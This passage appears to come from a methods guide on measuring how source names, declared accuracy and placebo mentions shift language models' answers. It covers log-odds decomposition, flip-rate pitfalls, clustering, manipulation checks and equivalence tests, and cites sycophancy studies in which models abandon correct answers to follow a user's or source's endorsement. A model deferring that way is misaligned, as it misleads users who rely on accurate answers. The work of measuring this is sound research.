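The interaction is the extra response to reliability when the source is known. It equals the difference between the two name effects (0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1), because both calculations use the same four numbers.

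Bayes' rule gives a shift of 0 for a source at chance and 1.95 for one that is right 70% of the time. The model's responses to reliability, 1.1 and 1.2, should be compared with that change of 1.95, so the model shows 56% to 62% of the warranted response. An unwarranted shift of 0.8 or 0.9, present even when the source is at chance, happens to make up most of the difference. For the invented source, this shift is 0.8, which brings the total at 70% to 1.9, close to the Bayesian value.

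In this example, reliability has the largest effect, merely mentioning an option has the second largest, and the source's name has little effect. A study that compared only two conditions, the known source at 70% and no cue, would have found a single shift of 2.1, which could have any of these causes.

### Additivity and interaction

Splitting the 0.8 into 0.6 and 0.2 assumes that naming (C) has the same effect in an endorsement as in the placebo sentence, which may be wrong. When an encyclopaedia endorses (C), the model may respond to the claim rather than the letter, in which case the source contributes more than 0.2. Or the model may treat the mention of (C) in the placebo sentence as a hint, in which case the 0.6 already includes some deference.

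Two extra conditions would partly test the additivity assumption. In both, the prompt describes the source and its record but replaces its choice with "xx", as Kumaran and colleagues did with their adviser. One also contains the placebo sentence. If naming (C) still adds about 0.6 with a source in the prompt, additivity becomes more plausible. The estimates of the responses to reliability and of the name effects don't depend on additivity, because they are calculated without the placebo.

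Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale. For an option that starts at 25%, the higher declared accuracy adds 26.4 percentage points for the invented source and 28.1 for the known one. For an option that starts at 80%, it adds 6.5 and 6.3 points. In percentage points, the effect is therefore slightly larger for the known source in the first case and slightly smaller in the second, although the interaction is 0.1 log-odds units in both. Log-odds are the better scale because a reader who followed Bayes' rule and believed the stated records would show no interaction on that scale.

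Changing the scale doesn't help when the answers have reached the ceiling. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested whether more reasoning changes how agents that operate graphical interfaces respond to nudges. With a social-influence nudge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the target every time at both levels of reasoning. The estimated interaction was 1.11, with a 95% interval from −3.42 to 7.10, so the true interaction could be large in either direction.

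### Why flip rates mislead

Suppose a researcher measures only how often the invented model switches from a correct answer to the endorsed wrong one. A correct answer flips only if the cue outweighs its truth margin, which is its lead over the endorsed answer. If the options that the source didn't endorse keep their proportions, a shift of 1.9 flips every correct answer with a margin below 1.9, and a shift of 2.1 also flips those with margins from 1.9 up to 2.1.

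Suppose 40 of 100 questions have a lead of 1.5 and the other 60 have a lead of 2.0. At 70% declared accuracy, the invented source flips 40 answers and the known source flips all 100. If the 60 questions have a lead of 2.5 instead, both sources flip only the other 40. The name effect is 0.2 in both cases, but the difference between the sources' flip rates falls from 60 percentage points to zero.

Comparisons between models have this problem too. De Marez and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of open-weight models on the same questions. Instruction tuning lowered the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3%. This doesn't show greater resistance to pressure, because the cues moved the tuned models 2.67 log-odds units further towards the false answer. The tuned models flipped less because their median truth margin had grown by 10.75 units, so they started further from the threshold.

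Log-odds shifts can also mislead when models differ in how widely they spread their probabilities. The truth margins of the tuned models varied 3.9 times as much as those of the base models. When De Marez and colleagues divided each shift by the model's spread, they found no clear difference in sensitivity. Raw shifts are therefore safest for comparing conditions within one model, as in the invented example. Comparisons between models should also report the scaled shifts.

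Yao and colleagues sorted each model's correct answers into five groups by lead and compared cues within each group. Within any one model, the push from a user's opinion varied across the groups by at most a factor of two or three, while the lead grew several-fold. The groups' flip rates therefore differed mostly because their leads differed.

Flip rates are still worth reporting because users see the changed answer. Seo and colleagues calculate four, one for each combination of whether the model's first answer was right and whether the user's opinion was right. This separates deference from instability, because a model that abandons a correct answer after the user has endorsed it can't be deferring to the user.

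### Repeated sampling and clustering by question

With 200 answers per prompt, the standard error is about 0.14 for the log-odds of an option near 50% and about 0.20 for the shift between two conditions. Both errors grow towards 0% and 100%. The half-count correction also limits the measured log-odds to about 6.0 with 200 answers, so shifts near the ends of the scale come out too small. Guo and colleagues simulated a model whose average shift was exactly constant, and the measured shift still dropped for options the model already chose almost every time.

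The experimenter can avoid most of this by using questions on which the endorsed option starts between 10% and 90%. A separate set of answers should decide which questions qualify, or the selection will favour questions whose baseline is off by chance. But the results then don't cover questions on which the model is nearly certain. Huang and Zhang found that such questions contributed about half of the total effect in the three models most influenced by a user's opinion. The effect on each question was small, but there were many of them.

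Collecting more answers per question can't replace adding more questions, because answers to the same question resemble one another. The analysis therefore has to treat each question as a cluster. *evalci* (2026), which presents a Python library for comparing evaluations, notes that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as those usually reported. It credits the formulas to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024).

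De Marez and colleagues compared base and tuned models using 28,704 pairs of results from only 87 questions. The drop of 7.0 percentage points in flip rate was reliable when they treated questions as the sample (95% interval 5.2 to 8.9), but not when they treated the 23 pairs of models as the sample. The result should therefore hold for new questions put to these models, but may not hold for other models.

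Suppose each component in the invented example varies across questions with a standard deviation of 0.8. With 200 questions, its standard error is 0.8/√200, or about 0.057. The 95% interval for the interaction then runs from −0.01 to 0.21, so there may be no interaction. An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 2.8 standard errors, which is 0.16 here. An 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.1 would require about 500 questions.

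The interaction is the difference between the name effects at 70% and at chance. Its interval includes zero, so the results don't establish that the name matters only when the source is reliable. This is true even though the interval for the name effect at 70% excludes zero, running from 0.09 to 0.31, while the interval at chance is the same as the interaction's and includes zero.

### Manipulation checks and new wordings

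A manipulation check tests whether the experimenter's change affected the model as intended. Here, the check is to ask the model separately for each source's expected accuracy, as in the screening-off test. A model may well discount the statement that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* was right on only 250 of 1,000 questions, and the name effect at chance accuracy would then partly measure that discounting.

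*Alignment Backfire* (2026) shows how a failed check can make results hard to interpret. One of its preregistered experiments used a system-prompt prefix meant to make models use more protective language. In the main experiment, the prefix didn't reliably do so in either model. The models still behaved in distinctive ways, but the link between the prefix and their behaviour remained unclear.

A model that misreads a source's stated accuracy, and so fails the check, is different from one that reads it correctly but doesn't use it. In Ravikiran and Vohra's experiment, Qwen3-32B switched from the correct answer to the source's wrong one in 27.3% of cases when the stated accuracy was 20%, and in 25.9% when it was 90%. Gemma 4 31B's switching rate rose from 1.3% to 58.6% between the same two levels. Qwen may have failed to process the number, treated it as false or given it no weight. Only a separate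 question about the source's accuracy could help distinguish these explanations.

The result also has to hold in wordings that weren't used to develop the experiment. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites earlier work in which formatting changes that preserved the meaning shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. It is sensible to write several versions of every cue, develop the analysis on some of them, and then run the rest on new questions without further changes. Huang and Zhang had found that models rank differently under stated opinions than under bare challenges. They tested this finding in the same way, with 80 new items and a fixed paraphrase of every line. The separation between the two kinds of pushback fell from 0.86 to 0.65 on their measure but remained clear.

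That separation also raises the question of construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains that scores should correlate with tests of similar phenomena (convergent validity) and only with those (discriminant validity). Huang and Zhang's models ranked similarly across different stated opinions (average correlation 0.82) and across different civil challenges (0.88), but their rankings on opinions and challenges were uncorrelated (−0.01). A single sycophancy score would therefore combine at least two different tendencies. In the combined experiment, models that respond strongly to a declared accuracy should also respond strongly to a track record. If their responses to reliability instead correlate with their responses to the placebo, the measure probably reflects a general tendency to change answers.

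### Claims of no effect and many comparisons

A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be large enough to matter. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), which compares how source labels affect people and language models, found no significant differences in the models' confidence ratings across source conditions and called the ratings "largely source-agnostic". The lack of significant differences isn't enough to support that description, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) instead tests whether a difference is provably smaller than a margin declared in advance.

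The standard method for showing that an effect is negligible uses two one-sided tests, one for whether the effect is below the upper margin and one for whether it is above the lower margin. At the 5% level, both succeed when the 90% interval lies entirely within the margins. Suppose the experimenter had decided in advance that a name effect between −0.2 and 0.2 is too small to matter, since an effect of 0.2 moves a probability of 50% only to 55%. When declared accuracy is at chance, the 90% interval for the name effect with 200 questions runs from 0.01 to 0.19 and passes. With 60 questions it would run from −0.07 to 0.27 and fail, even though an ordinary test would find no significant difference. When declared accuracy is 70%, the interval is 0.11 to 0.29 even with 200 questions, so the experiment can't show that the effect is negligible.

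The margin needs a reason that doesn't come from the results. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose 5 percentage points because the differences of interest were 30 to 48 points, and also reported results for 3 and 7 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) took its margins from the data, so it treats them only as limits on how large an effect could be. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that in a very large experiment, such as one with more than 11,000 paired trials, even an effect too small to matter will differ significantly from chance.

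Testing the seven components in ten models would take 70 tests. If there were no effects, an average of 3.5 tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The Holm correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/70, the next with 0.05/69, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. It is better to name a few main tests in advance and report the rest with intervals but no claim of significance. Huang and Zhang chose nine main tests only after a first analysis of their data, and the Holm correction doesn't account for that choice. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good also increases false positives. In a simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), 100 such checks produced false positives in 37.6% of studies.

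### Reading the results

The explanations predict different patterns across the main conditions and the two arms, but most patterns leave at least one rival.

| Result | Explanation it favours | Rival it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| The placebo moves the answer as far as every source cue | Mention of the option | The model takes the placebo as a hint |
| Source cues beat the placebo equally, whatever the name or declared accuracy | A general habit of following endorsements | The model trusts the user who passed on the endorsement |
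| The shift grows with declared accuracy and is the same for both names | Use of reliability | A response to larger numbers in any endorsement |
| The known source leads by the same amount at both accuracies, even with a longer record | The source's identity | The model doesn't believe the record or ignores its length |
| The known source's lead shrinks as the stated record grows | Reputation combined with the stated record | Shifts near the ceiling come out too small |
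| The response to accuracy is larger for the known source | The model finds records of familiar sources more credible | The interaction depends on the scale |
| The preference follows the record when the names are swapped | In-context learning | The model follows whichever source was right most recently |
| An answer resists the cue only when it appears as the model's own | Consistency pressure | The model expects other models to be less accurate |
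| Flip rates differ but log-odds shifts don't | Different baseline confidence | The log-odds measure is too noisy to show the difference |
| The effect disappears in new wordings | A response to particular phrases | The new wordings state the source or its accuracy less clearly |
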